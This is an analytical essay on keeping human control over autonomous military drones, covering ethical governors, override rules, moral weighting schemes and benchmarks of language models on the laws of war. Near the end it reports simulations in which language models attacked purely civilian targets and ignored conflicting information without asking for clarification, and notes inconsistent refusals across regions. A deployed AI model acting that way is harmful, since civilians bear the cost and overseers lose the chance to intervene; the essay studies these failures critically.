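Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have helped some patients, but a good deal of evidence suggests that they don't improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations beforehand go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt replies that an army can restrict a machine to a few functions that people can plan for, and that the machine cannot change its mind about the agreement.

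Restricting the machine is a good answer, but its inability to depart from the directive is a comfort only if the directive is right. A hospital patient may have a relative or doctor at the bedside who can interpret the directive in light of what has happened since it was signed, and the drone has no equivalent. Patients also sign for their own bodies. Devitt considers the objection that commanders don't share the patient's risk, and answers that they risk blame and psychological harm. But the people under the drone have signed nothing, so the commander's informed consent cannot do for them what a patient's own consent does for the patient.

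### Orders that people and machines can both read

A directive in ordinary prose still needs translating into a form that a machine can follow. Don Brutzman, Curtis Blais, Robert McGhee and Duane Davis have worked on this for years at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California. Their long-term aim is to show that no technological limit prevents people from applying to robots the ethical constraints that already apply to humans.

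*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes a three-step method for preparing orders. Planners first write the orders in a form that both people and machines can read, using an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary that defines the things and actions in a mission and how they relate. Software then checks the orders for logical coherence. Finally, the planners run the orders in a simulation to see what happens. They repeat the three steps until the orders are ready.

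In an invented example, an order sets a no-go zone of 500 metres around a school, a time limit of 40 minutes, and a rule that the drone needs permission to descend below 100 metres. If another line tells the drone to hover over a bridge 300 metres from the school, the software can find the contradiction before launch, while a tired planner might miss it. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* says validated orders should give commanders confidence that machines will do what people tell them to do and will not do what people forbid. The orders themselves may still be bad, because this confidence is only about whether the machine will obey them.

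Brutzman and colleagues applied the method to four naval missions of increasing difficulty: recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, stopping pirates and dealing with a decoy. In the decoy mission, an enemy makes a hospital ship emit the electronic signals of a warship. A defender that reacts at once sends a swarm of robots against the ship and commits a war crime, while one that must orient itself and check before acting holds back.

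This case also shows why the logic check is not enough. "Counterattack ships that emit these signals" and "never attack a hospital ship" look compatible until somebody imagines a hospital ship that emits the signals. The simulation exposes the conflict only if somebody has included such a ship. The researchers' remedy relies partly on human oversight. At the highest of their four qualification levels for unmanned systems, a person has to confirm what the ship is and authorise lethal force.

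They concluded that people can now maintain ethical control over long distances and periods, even with poor communications and an enemy trying to deceive them. That goes further than their evidence, which came from simulations of missions they had designed themselves. Raytheon, a weapons manufacturer, funded the work and employed one of the three authors. The method is still useful because it forces planners to state exactly what they mean and catches some mistakes with little effort.

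### When a final yes comes too late

Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, argue that requiring human approval only before a machine uses lethal force leaves most of the problem unsolved. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, they call this standard solution "as obvious as it is wrong". By the time a person is asked to approve, the software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, so the person can only choose from the remaining options. Requiring approval for every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes the software attractive.

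In the quarry, for instance, targeting software might rank the trucks first and send the drone there with fuel for a single pass. The supervisor could only approve or reject the attack on the trucks, not wait until the families had moved on. Under "synthesized command and control", the commander's intent would shape the earlier steps too. Designers would translate it into constraints and weights, so the software might have sent a drone with enough fuel to wait, even at some loss of military value.

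Annett and Giordano describe a system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), in which the frequency f represents how quickly and how often a component of the behaviour changes. The commander's intent and policy limits have low frequencies because they last, while reactions to local events have high ones. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each component, and applying it to A(f) gives the governed behaviour, S(f). If this works like an ordinary filter, S(f) = W(f) × A(f). With made-up weights of 1 for lasting goals and 0.2 for sudden changes of plan, the system would keep to its goals and resist most distractions.

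However, how fast something changes is a poor guide to how much it matters. The tractor requires a sudden change of plan, which this filter would suppress, while the lasting goal of destroying the trucks would pass through at full strength. Designers could give a high weight to sudden halts for civilians, but then they would have to specify which events count, which was the original problem. So far the article only sketches a method. It reports no tests, and it defines S(f) once as the system's realised behaviour and once as supervisory constraints.

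Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, had already used the same name for a model in which designating or attacking a target required immediate human approval. They defended the resulting delay because it allowed better judgment. The 2026 article gives good reasons to guide the steps before the final decision, but those reasons don't justify dropping that decision, and a commander could have both the guidance and the final decision.

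### A flight over a village, written out

TNO's village flight is simple enough to write out in full, though all the details here are invented. Suppose an army wants to know whether an aid convoy can use the village's road and bridge. The commander tells the planner, "Get me clear pictures of the road and the bridge. Stay away from the shrine, don't spy on people at home, don't frighten anyone, and use common sense." The planner might turn this into the following instructions.

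| The commander's wish | Instruction to the drone | Kind of instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures of the road and the bridge | Follow the marked route once at 60 metres and photograph both | Permitted action |
| Stay away from the shrine | Do not go within 150 metres of it | Prohibition |
| Don't spy on people at home | Do not point the camera at houses, and delete any picture that shows a courtyard | Prohibition |
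| Don't frighten anyone | Spend no more than ten minutes over the village, in daylight | Limit |
| Use common sense | Leave the village and ask if wind pushes the drone off its route, if smoke hides the bridge or if anyone aims a weapon at it | Condition for asking |

To write the instructions, the planner has to decide things that the commander left open. At 120 metres the drone would disturb fewer people, but its pictures might not show a crack in the bridge. By writing "60 metres", the planner has decided how much disturbance the pictures are worth, and the commander should know that before approving the flight. The rule about courtyards may be too strict. If houses line the road, the drone could delete most of the pictures it was sent to take. A trial on older pictures of the village would show whether this is likely.

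"Use common sense" is the hardest wish to translate. The version in the table covers only three events that the planner happened to think of.

Thirty mourners carrying a coffin along the road to the cemetery are 400 metres from the shrine when the drone arrives. The drone is on its route, at the right height and within its ten minutes. The air is clear and nobody is aiming a weapon. The drone therefore complies fully with its instructions when it flies over the mourners at 60 metres and photographs them. A logic check would not have helped, because the instructions don't contradict one another.

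The planner could add a rule against flying over funerals, but the drone would have to recognise a funeral, and the rule would not cover a wedding. In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues mention a broader rule, that a surveillance drone may not fly low over civilians. This would protect mourners even if nobody had foreseen a funeral, but in a village a single farmer would be enough to turn the drone back. A compromise might read: "If there are more than ten people within 100 metres of the route ahead, climb to 300 metres and ask." The drone would only have to count people, not understand what they were doing, though it would ask many unnecessary questions on market day.

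That rule works because it reflects the planner's unwritten assumption that the road would be nearly empty. Planners could include such assumptions deliberately. Devitt's directive gives the machine baseline information to compare with what it finds, and the baseline could list the planner's expectations about people as well as terrain and weather. If the planner expected two or three people on a road and the drone finds thirty, it has a reason to ask, whatever they are doing there. The drone would still miss a surprise that doesn't affect anything it measures, such as one widow kneeling at a roadside grave. But it would catch many events that no planner would have thought to name, and an unarmed drone that gets no answer can usually return to base and try again the next day.

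### Choosing where a machine may operate

If planners cannot write adequate instructions for a place, the army can keep the machine out of it. Engineers who build self-driving cars already specify an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which a car can drive itself. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea from what a system can do to what it ought to do. A military system's *moral operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which, given its design, it behaves in a morally acceptable way. An army might allow armed ground robots on an open battlefield but not in a town. If a system is both very destructive and very unpredictable, there may be no acceptable conditions, and the rule then amounts to a ban.

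Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate the idea with Goalkeeper, a gun system made by Thales that protects ships against missiles. It can fire autonomously, but navies use that mode only in open water and against fast incoming missiles. These missiles are easy to identify, and debris falling over open water is less likely to hurt anyone. They also arrive within seconds, so the situation has little time to change. The crew makes the important moral decision when it switches the autonomous mode on.

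Goalkeeper would leave its domain if the ship sailed into a crowded harbour, even though the gun had not changed. Enemark argues more generally that less human control may be acceptable in uncluttered environments, those with few civilians or friendly forces, but only if the environment stays uncluttered or the system can leave quickly when it fills up. Somebody or something has to notice the change. A ship's crew can see that they are approaching a harbour, but the village drone has only its sensors and instructions to rely on.

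Software can keep a drone inside a boundary on a map or below a certain speed. Moral boundaries are harder to draw because people disagree about them and cannot measure much of what matters. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect these boundaries to remain blurred, and conclude that people, not the machine, must judge when a system should leave its domain and must be free to decide that it should not be used in a given context.

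### Two readings of the Harpy

In their 2025 paper, van Diggelen and colleagues use the Harpy, the radar-hunting weapon that Enemark criticises, as an example of prior control that works. The user specifies the radar's signature, and the Harpy searches for no more than two hours, so the user has to foresee only what might happen in that time. The designers did not intend the weapon for unpredictable places such as cities. Enemark objects that even within these limits, a Harpy would not spare people who arrive after launch.

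The TNO paper and Enemark are closer than they seem. The TNO paper credits the user with control only if the user's picture of those two hours was accurate. If a family stops beside the radar, the picture was wrong, and by the paper's reasoning about the funeral, the user may have lost control. Enemark would hardly disagree. The two still differ on whether the user has enough control at launch, when nobody knows if a family will come.

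A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the cap can reduce the risk to civilians. Suppose there is a 2% chance that civilians come near the radar in any ten-minute period, independent of the other periods. Over two hours, or twelve periods, the chance that they come at least once is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. A cap of 20 minutes would cut it to about 4%. But if the radar is on a remote hilltop, where the chance in any ten minutes is 0.1%, the chance over the full two hours is only about 1.2%.

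So the cap helps, but the choice of place may help more, and the user has to know the place well enough to estimate the risk. A commander could defend launching a Harpy at the hilltop, but launching one at the busier site would be much harder to defend if the army had a weapon that somebody could call off.

### Whether limits make a machine an extension of its user

Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, gives the fullest defence of weapons that nobody supervises after launch. He argues that such a weapon can still be under meaningful human control if it extends its user's will. The user can rule out many outcomes before launch. A drone with one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, a drone with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and a timer can end the search after an hour. The user also chooses the place and time, and can require several sensors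 to agree before the weapon attacks.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A competent user would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving their machines. Each precaution narrows what the weapon might do until it closely matches what the user wants. Wood thinks it is enough for people to set the rules for firing, even if they aren't watching when the weapon fires.

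His conditions are that users act in good faith and understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, and that the weapon does not go on learning in the field. He also describes the reverse case, in which a person presses the button but has handed the decision to the targeting software by approving whatever it recommends. This point is persuasive and supports Annett and Giordano's complaint that a person's final approval may mean very little.

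Wood replies to critics who demand live oversight that people control many things without controlling the results. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing controls the grenade, even if a civilian turns out to be inside. Wood also imagines setting a thermostat in the morning and forgetting that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and needs a warm room. The room gets too cold, but he says he was in control of the thermostat all along.

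The village planner is in much the same position. In Wood's view, the planner controlled the drone throughout, and the only question is whether it was careless not to think of a funeral. In TNO's view, the planner may have lost control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues are stricter. They require a system under meaningful human control to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and the drone over the funeral did not do so.

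Wood's view makes it harder for a commander to escape blame by pointing out that the weapon was out of reach, but it sets a low standard for meaningful control. He accepts that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun but uses it with criminal negligence. An army could meet that standard and have no means of sparing the families in the quarry. If meaningful control requires the time, information and means to make the moral decisions, the commander of an unsupervised drone decided about the trucks but not about the families, because nobody knew they would be there.

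The commander would also have wanted the drone to stop if families came, so a drone told only to destroy the trucks carries out just part of what he wants. A grenade has the same defect, but only for a few seconds. Wood accepts that precautions need to become more extensive as the time and distance between launch and impact grow. For a 25-minute flight, the order should therefore include the exceptions the commander would make if he were watching, and the drone should be able to recognise when one of them applies.

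## Checks the machine makes on its own actions

An order to hold fire if anyone comes within 200 metres of the trucks protects the families only if the drone checks it before every shot. An *ethical governor* is software that makes this check and blocks any action that breaks the legal or ethical constraints people have coded into it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues had a working prototype by 2009, and the US Army paid for the research. The Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)* describes the goal as "an artificial conscience", though the prototype is more modest than that and easier to inspect.

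### How the governor reaches a verdict

The governor is named after the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe bounds. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner place the governor between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the software proposes an attack, the governor checks that choice separately.

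Let P be the set of everything the robot could do. Some of these responses are lethal, and some of the lethal ones satisfy every constraint. Arkin calls this permitted subset P<sub>l-ethical</sub>. When the robot proposes a lethal response ρ, the governor applies a simple rule:

- if ρ belongs to P<sub>l-ethical</sub>, the robot carries it out;
- if not, the governor replaces ρ with ∅, the null response, and the weapon does not fire.

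The permitted responses depend on the situation, so nobody could list them beforehand, and the governor works them out from two kinds of constraint. A *prohibition* forbids an attack and comes from the laws of war or from the rules of engagement, a military's orders on when, where and how force may be used. An *obligation*, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", comes only from the rules of engagement. The governor permits an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, so the robot will not attack a lawful target unless the rules of engagement require that kind of attack.

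Each constraint has a plain-language description, a note of its origin, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical formula. The formula that protects cultural sites is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", where "discriminated" means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Changing a constraint that encodes the laws of war requires special "two-key" permission, but rules for a single mission are easier to change.

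In the quarry example, the army could add a prohibition that applies when the drone has identified a truck and detected a person within 200 metres of it. The governor reassesses the evidence every time the robot proposes an attack, so its decision can change during the flight. It would allow the strike in the seventeenth minute, block it in the eighteenth when the tractor stops, and allow it again if the families drive on.

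When the governor blocks an attack, it warns the operator and sends the reason to the robot's planning software, which can look for another course of action. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the software reclassifies that person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner.

An attack that passes these checks then goes through a proportionality step. The software compares the available ways of carrying it out, discards any that would break a prohibition, and looks for the one that would do the least harm. The maximum harm allowed also depends on the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a target at level 1 justified no collateral damage, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount.

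The designers made these values up for the demonstration, but any such scale leaves the hardest judgment to whoever assigns the level. Since "high" is the top category, a target at level 5 has no ceiling. The level can also go out of date. If two of the three trucks drive away, the attack is worth less, but the governor will keep using the old level unless someone lowers it.

### What the demonstrations assumed

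Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. A simulated drone patrolled an area with two zones where it could attack. By default it tried to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

In one demonstration, enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral inside one of the zones. The drone proposed an attack, but the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack and reported why. The scenario is loosely based on a 2006 event in which the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

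In another case, an enemy convoy stopped between a hospital, a full apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected options that would have damaged either building and found one that spared both but could still kill the people in the taxi. It allowed this option because the convoy was at level 2, where low collateral damage was acceptable.

The software did what its designers intended, but in both demonstrations they assumed that the drone could identify what it was looking at. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that, when they wrote, machines could not identify targets accurately in most situations. They expected machines eventually to do it better than people because they would have faster processing and more sensors. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but the simulations tested only the governor's logic and can't show how many people it would save over a real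 town.

The cemetery also made the problem easy, because cemeteries are marked on maps. The governor did not recognise that people were mourning. If the same group had stopped to pray in a field, this prohibition would not have applied, even if half of them were villagers, and protecting the villagers would have required another rule.

Missing evidence is a more general weakness. A prohibition blocks an attack only if the software has registered the fact that triggers it. If the families are sitting in the shade and the camera misses them, the governor will not intervene. An army could instead require positive evidence of safety, for example that the drone has had a clear view of the whole 200 metres within the past 30 seconds and found nobody there. The drone would then stop more often, because smoke or shade would be enough to prevent an attack.

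### Overriding the governor

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe a related component, the *responsibility advisor*, which makes people accept responsibility explicitly. Before a mission, the operator logs in with the date of their latest training and chooses from missions that a commander has approved. The screen then shows the obligations to attack, each with its justification and some relevant past cases, and the operator must accept each obligation separately. The operator then reviews any prohibitions that have changed since the training and types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

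To test the advisor, an experimenter played a new user preparing two missions, and it displayed the right duties. The test did not show that operators would act on them. Operators could click through the list quickly, as people can with the conditions of a software licence.

The advisor also manages overrides during the mission. The operator can reverse the governor's verdict in either direction:

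| Governor's verdict | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | No | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | Yes | The weapon cannot fire |

One operator can stop an attack immediately, without reading any explanation. To fire when the governor has forbidden it, two people must each send a coded authorisation, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator has to read and tick off every constraint the attack would break. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and to international authorities. From that point the designers regard the machine as an extension of the people who gave the order, and those people accept all responsibility.

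The override command in the table is dangerous because it reverses whatever verdict the governor holds at that moment. Suppose the supervisor sees the tractor and overrides the governor's permission to fire. A second later, the drone's own software detects the families and changes the verdict to "do not fire". If the override is still active, it reverses that verdict too, and the drone is permitted to fire. The two-person rule should prevent this, but only if the software applies it again whenever the verdict changes. A separate stop command that forbids firing whatever the verdict would be safer.

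An override to fire seems to defeat the governor's purpose. Arkin and colleagues defend it by citing the philosopher Michael Walzer, who holds that people may set aside the laws of war only in the face of imminent catastrophe. Yet they generally advise against using the override and say it may be wise to leave it out altogether, so that the system can err only on the side of not firing.

Leaving out the override looks like the better choice. In a real catastrophe, an army would have other weapons that people can fire themselves, so one drone's refusal would rarely matter much. In ordinary operations, people would always be tempted to use the override. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, told the Russian-language outlet RTVI that people will certainly switch off a drone's moral code when they want to. He sees people as the problem and suspects that AI would follow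 the laws of war better than they have.

A better argument for some kind of override is that the governor can be wrong about the facts. An old map may mark a building as a hospital years after the hospital moved, while soldiers are under fire from its roof. The soldiers only need the map corrected, so the army could let two people change the entry, keep a record of the change, and leave the prohibition on attacking hospitals in force. Someone could lie about the building, but the lie would be on record for an investigator to check.

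### Disarming a robot after it has done harm

Arkin's group also designed an *ethical adaptor*, which restricts a robot after an attack has gone wrong. *An ethical adaptor* (2009) presents it as a model of guilt, though its designers stress that the robot does not feel any. The model represents guilt as a number that can rise during a mission but never fall. After each strike, the robot compares the harm it predicted with the harm that people or sensors report, and raises the number if the reported harm is greater by more than a set margin. When the number crosses a threshold, the adaptor switches off the most destructive weapons, and at the maximum it switches off all of them. The robot can then continue as a scout, but it stays disarmed until people have reviewed the mission, unless an operator overrides the restriction.

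In one of the designers' simulations, a drone predicted no civilian harm, but its strike killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. The adaptor calculated:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The 2 is the number of civilian deaths, each with a weight of 1. The adaptor added 50 because civilian casualties were one level higher than the mission allowed, and 25 because damage to buildings was also one level too high. It multiplied the total by 0.75 because the mission was of medium importance. The result was high enough to switch off the drone's most destructive weapons. A second strike also killed civilians unexpectedly and raised the number to its maximum of 100, which disarmed the drone completely.

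The deaths contributed only 1.5 of the 57.75 points. If the mission had allowed for that much harm, the adaptor would have added 1.5 points at most. A single death among friendly forces would have raised the number to its maximum. The designers chose these weights arbitrarily and do not recommend them for real missions. Still, the adaptor mostly reacts to unexpected harm, which makes sense for a safety device, because a drone that has just misjudged a strike may well misjudge the next one.

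The multiplier for importance makes less sense. On a mission of high importance it falls to 0.5, so the same strike would add only 38.5 points and the drone might keep weapons it would otherwise lose. An important mission may justify taking more risk, but it does not make the drone's predictions more reliable.

The adaptor also works only if someone finds out what happened. In the simulation, ground forces discovered the two deaths. If nobody looks, the number stays at zero and the drone remains fully armed. This matters in practice because Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the British defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm.

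### Omand's weights

In Arkin's governor, no military gain can justify breaking a prohibition. David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, instead wants to code moral weights into machines so that they can make trade-offs. In 2014 he chaired a commission that concluded nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions. In his 2026 essay *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, he says that recent advances in AI have changed his mind.

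Omand argues that a warship under attack from a swarm of drones may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to approve each shot. He therefore wants the machine to weigh what a person would weigh: military effect against civilian harm, confidence against time pressure, and reversibility against the need to act. Commanders would give each consideration a weight, much as they now set rules of engagement. The machine would look for the best option under those weights and log how it reached its decision. The commander who set the weights would be accountable for mistakes.

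He argues that this would make moral reasoning easier to examine than a soldier's three-second decision under fire. He also expects fewer errors, though the essay gives no test results. He doesn't say whether any limits would be absolute.

Omand gives no formula, but an invented example shows how such a system could work. The drone has detected the two families, eight people in all, beside the trucks. Its software assigns only a 10% probability that they are civilians and a 90% probability that they are guards. The drone can strike now or wait ten minutes. The commander has assigned 100 points to destroying the trucks and minus 20 to each civilian death.

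If the drone strikes now, it has a 95% chance of destroying the trucks and will kill all eight people. If it waits, the people will have left, but the trucks may have left too, so the chance of destroying them falls to 75%. The scores are:

- strike now: 0.95 × 100 − 0.10 × 8 × 20 = 79
- wait: 0.75 × 100 = 75

The drone strikes. A small change in one number would have saved the families:

| What changes | Strike now | Wait | Verdict |
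|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79 | 75 | Strike |
| Each civilian death counts 30 instead of 20 | 71 | 75 | Wait |
| The probability that they are civilians is 13% instead of 10% | 74.2 | 75 | Wait |
| The chance of destroying the trucks after waiting is 80% instead of 75% | 79 | 80 | Wait |

The log would record all of this. An investigator could use it to see that the commander valued the trucks as highly as five civilian lives, which commanders seldom have to state explicitly, and that the software's guess about the people was badly wrong.

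But the calculation counts eight people who are probably guards as 0.8 of a civilian death. Under Additional Protocol I, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Lawyers disagree about how much doubt this takes, but if the rule applies here, the drone has to count eight civilian deaths, which lowers the score for striking now to −65.

Hardly any recognition software could reliably tell a 10% probability from a 13% one, so the drone in this example could recalculate with slightly different numbers before acting. If the result changes, it could hold fire or ask the supervisor. There is time to ask in the quarry, where the drone has seven minutes, but there would not be on a ship with only seconds to respond.

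### What the critics of weights get right

Enemark's objection that a life and a truckload of ammunition have no common measure applies to Omand's proposal. Omand could answer that commanders make such trade-offs anyway, and that putting numbers on them only makes them explicit. But a commander in the field judges a particular case, while a weight applies to every case until someone changes it. Omand wants the weights to adapt to context. A supervisor who has time to adjust them for the families also has time to decide whether to strike. If the machine adjusts them itself, the commander no longer really sets them.

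Milmo and Down (2026) reported in the Guardian article *Killer drones* in June 2026 that some observers think weapons will need something like a moral framework. In HuffPost's *Drones autónomos con licencia para matar*, Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey doubts that people understand morality well enough to codify it, and says they can't expect machines to embody it until they do. His condition is too strict, because armies write rules of engagement without first settling what morality is.

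Jessica Dorsey, the Utrecht lawyer, asks whose morality the drones would follow. According to the Croatian site tportal, she also warns that if people set the rules wrongly, the machines could repeat the same mistake on a large scale, and so fast that it would be hard to untangle afterwards. This second objection is more serious for a commander, who can at least answer the first by pointing to the law. If the rules give civilian lives too little weight, the error affects every drone that uses them, whereas a tired officer who undervalues civilian lives makes bad decisions on one shift. The army could also correct the weight in every drone at once, if somebody noticed the error. Arkin later worked on a version of the question of whose morality to follow. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a project on how robots can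 reconcile the different answers that ethical frameworks give.

Enemark's point that a machine measures only physical stand-ins for what matters morally also applies to Omand's variables. According to RTVI, Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, says that AI only processes data and cannot judge, for instance, who is a combatant or whether an attack is proportionate. The example supports his worry, whether or not AI could ever make such judgments. The families died because the software mistook them for guards, and they could have died even if a commander had set a careful weight on civilian lives.

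Zee Talat, a machine-learning specialist at the University of Edinburgh, objects that a language model favours the most probable answer, and questions whether morality follows probability, HuffPost reported. The objection applies less to a formula with explicit weights, where probabilities describe the facts and people choose the values. But it exposes an ambiguity in Omand's proposal, because he says both that commanders would assign the weights and that people would encode their moral reasoning through training. A commander can read and change a weight in a formula, but a neural network's training is spread over a vast number of internal settings, and nobody can simply read off how much weight it gives a civilian life. The transparency Omand promises therefore requires keeping the weights outside the network, which leaves the new AI to supply only the estimates of facts.

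Omand claims only that machines' variables and weights can reflect moral reasoning that people have already done, not that machines are moral agents in any philosophically robust sense. This is a fair reply to critics who say that a machine cannot be a moral being. It does not answer the objections about the mistaken estimate and the fixed exchange rate, which apply whether or not the machine is a moral being.

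Some in the industry would do without moral variables. Alex Fink, who runs the American-Ukrainian drone software company Swarmer, envisages a person confirming that no friendly forces will be in an area for the next 15 minutes, after which every vehicle there becomes an approved target, according to tportal. The person would also have to take responsibility for judging that no civilians will be there. In the quarry, this would make the tractor itself a target. Omand's machine would at least include the families in its calculation, though it might give them too little weight.

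### How language models judge the laws of war

Researchers have begun to test how well general-purpose language models handle such decisions. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is working on its own ethics benchmarks. The largest recent test, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed, and asked for a course of action. Three language models scored the answers using checklists that military law experts had based on legal principles. A model's compliance score is the share of the scenarios' legal tests that its recommendations passed.

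| Model | Compliance score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
| Three large models with open weights | 75.6% to 82.2% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 31.0% to 38.5% |

Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27%. The models that recognised the most legal constraints also broke the fewest, which suggests that the main problem was failing to recognise a constraint. Small models sometimes recommended striking a hospital without mentioning its protected status.

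The small models matter because a drone that loses its radio link can use only what it carries. Engineers often compress such models by storing their internal numbers less precisely. At the strongest compression Li and colleagues tried, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance score fell from 31.0% to 7.5%, and the model still took an average of 17 seconds to answer. Stronger models of every size have appeared since the tests in January and February 2026, so current models would probably score higher, but the gap between large and small models may well remain.

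Li and colleagues also removed or contradicted part of the information and scored the quality of the models' tactical decisions. The best model's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40% of the information was missing, and to 0.48 when 40% was contradictory. The models did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification. They tended to pick one of the conflicting reports and ignore the other, or to use a simple rule such as comparing troop numbers. For a drone over the quarry, this may be worse than a low legal score, because a system that doesn't detect when it is uncertain will not call the supervisor.

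Refusing to answer was a poor sign of good judgment. The leading commercial models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the post-Soviet region, where the violence was similar. Letting the models reason before answering raised compliance slightly, by 3.8 percentage points on average. Li and colleagues suggest telling a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything. That would be easy to do, but they tested the models' built-in reasoning modes, not this instruction, which may work less well.

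Older models did badly in a longer test. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each, copies of one model played six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Gemini-2.5 attacked at least one purely civilian target in 16.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. Expected civilian casualties per strike on civilian or dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

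These figures are weak evidence of how often a model would attack civilians in a real war. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and there was no human baseline. The rise over time is more relevant to guidance during a mission, because a single-question test would miss it. Drinkall also describes a useful 2025 study by Mavi and colleagues that gave models plainly unlawful orders to see whether they would refuse. That study doesn't cover the case of the drone in the quarry, which has a lawful order that has become wrong, not an order to kill the families.

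The most useful result for designers may come from Li and colleagues' check of their scoring method. Five models assessed decisions in 27 scenarios, once with the experts' checklists and once using their own legal judgment. The models agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time with the checklists and 71.1% without. With the checklists, they also wrongly judged lawful decisions unlawful less often, in 6.2% of cases instead of 20%. The sample is small, but these models were clearly better at applying rules written by people than at relying on their own judgment.

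This suggests giving a language model a smaller task than making the decision. It could describe the scene, such as eight people resting, some of them children, and compare that description with the army's rules. The army could use the model's output to stop an attack, but never to allow one that the governor has blocked. A false alarm would then cause a delay or a missed target. The model would still fail to detect some families, so a supervisor who can see the quarry would have to keep watching too.

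## Sharing decisions between people and machines during the mission

The drone flies over the quarry looking for trucks while a supervisor watches, and either of them may detect the tractor first. The army has to decide before launch whether the drone will then wait for the supervisor, request a decision, or carry on unless the supervisor stops it.

### Five patterns of control

In their 2025 paper, van Diggelen and colleagues describe five patterns of meaningful human control, in order of increasing complexity. The patterns differ in what people control (actions, a goal or joint work), when they control it and who controls it. Each of these three aspects has three options, which gives 27 possible combinations. The researchers admit that choosing these five is somewhat arbitrary, but the patterns cover the military systems that people argue about most.

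| Pattern | What the person must know | What the machine must do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | What is happening now and who could be harmed | Follow instructions exactly and at once | The link drops, or events move too fast for the person |
| Distributed real-time | Each person knows a part, and the crew together knows the whole | The same, for several people | A fact doesn't reach the person who needs it |
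| Prior | What may happen later | Carry out precise instructions without further contact | Something happens that the planner didn't foresee |
| Goal-based | What may happen later, and how the machine turns a goal into actions | Choose its own actions to reach the goal | The person cannot predict what the machine will do |
| Teaming | How far the machine deserves trust | Coordinate with people and involve them when necessary | The trust is misplaced, or the person stops paying attention |

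Real-time control includes both steering a small camera drone by hand and watching a machine and stepping in when necessary. The supervisor over the quarry therefore has real-time control even while only watching, as long as the picture is accurate and a command would arrive in time.

The distributed pattern suits work that is too much for one person. A Reaper, a large armed drone flown remotely, has a pilot and a sensor operator, and often a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. None of them has to know everything. But if the analyst sees the tractor and the pilot doesn't hear about it, the families may die even though the crew had the information.

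Goal-based control resembles prior control, which depends on foreseeing what the machine may meet, but it leaves the machine more freedom. For example, a commander might give a drone the goal "find out whether a convoy can cross the bridge" instead of the instruction "photograph the bridge from this point." The drone might then fly over somebody's courtyard to get a better angle, so the commander needs to understand how it chooses its actions, though not how its software works. Similarly, a driver can use a navigation system knowing only that it will stay on the roads and obey basic traffic rules.

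Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate the danger with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about fictional swarms of tiny drones that kill people whose faces match an uploaded picture. The operator would have to know whether a drone would attack a target surrounded by bystanders, how it would tell similar people apart and what it would do if it couldn't see a face clearly. They think an operator is unlikely to know all this, so they don't consider the weapon controllable enough. Drones given a broader goal, such as "win the battle", would be even harder to control.

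### When a more complex pattern is justified

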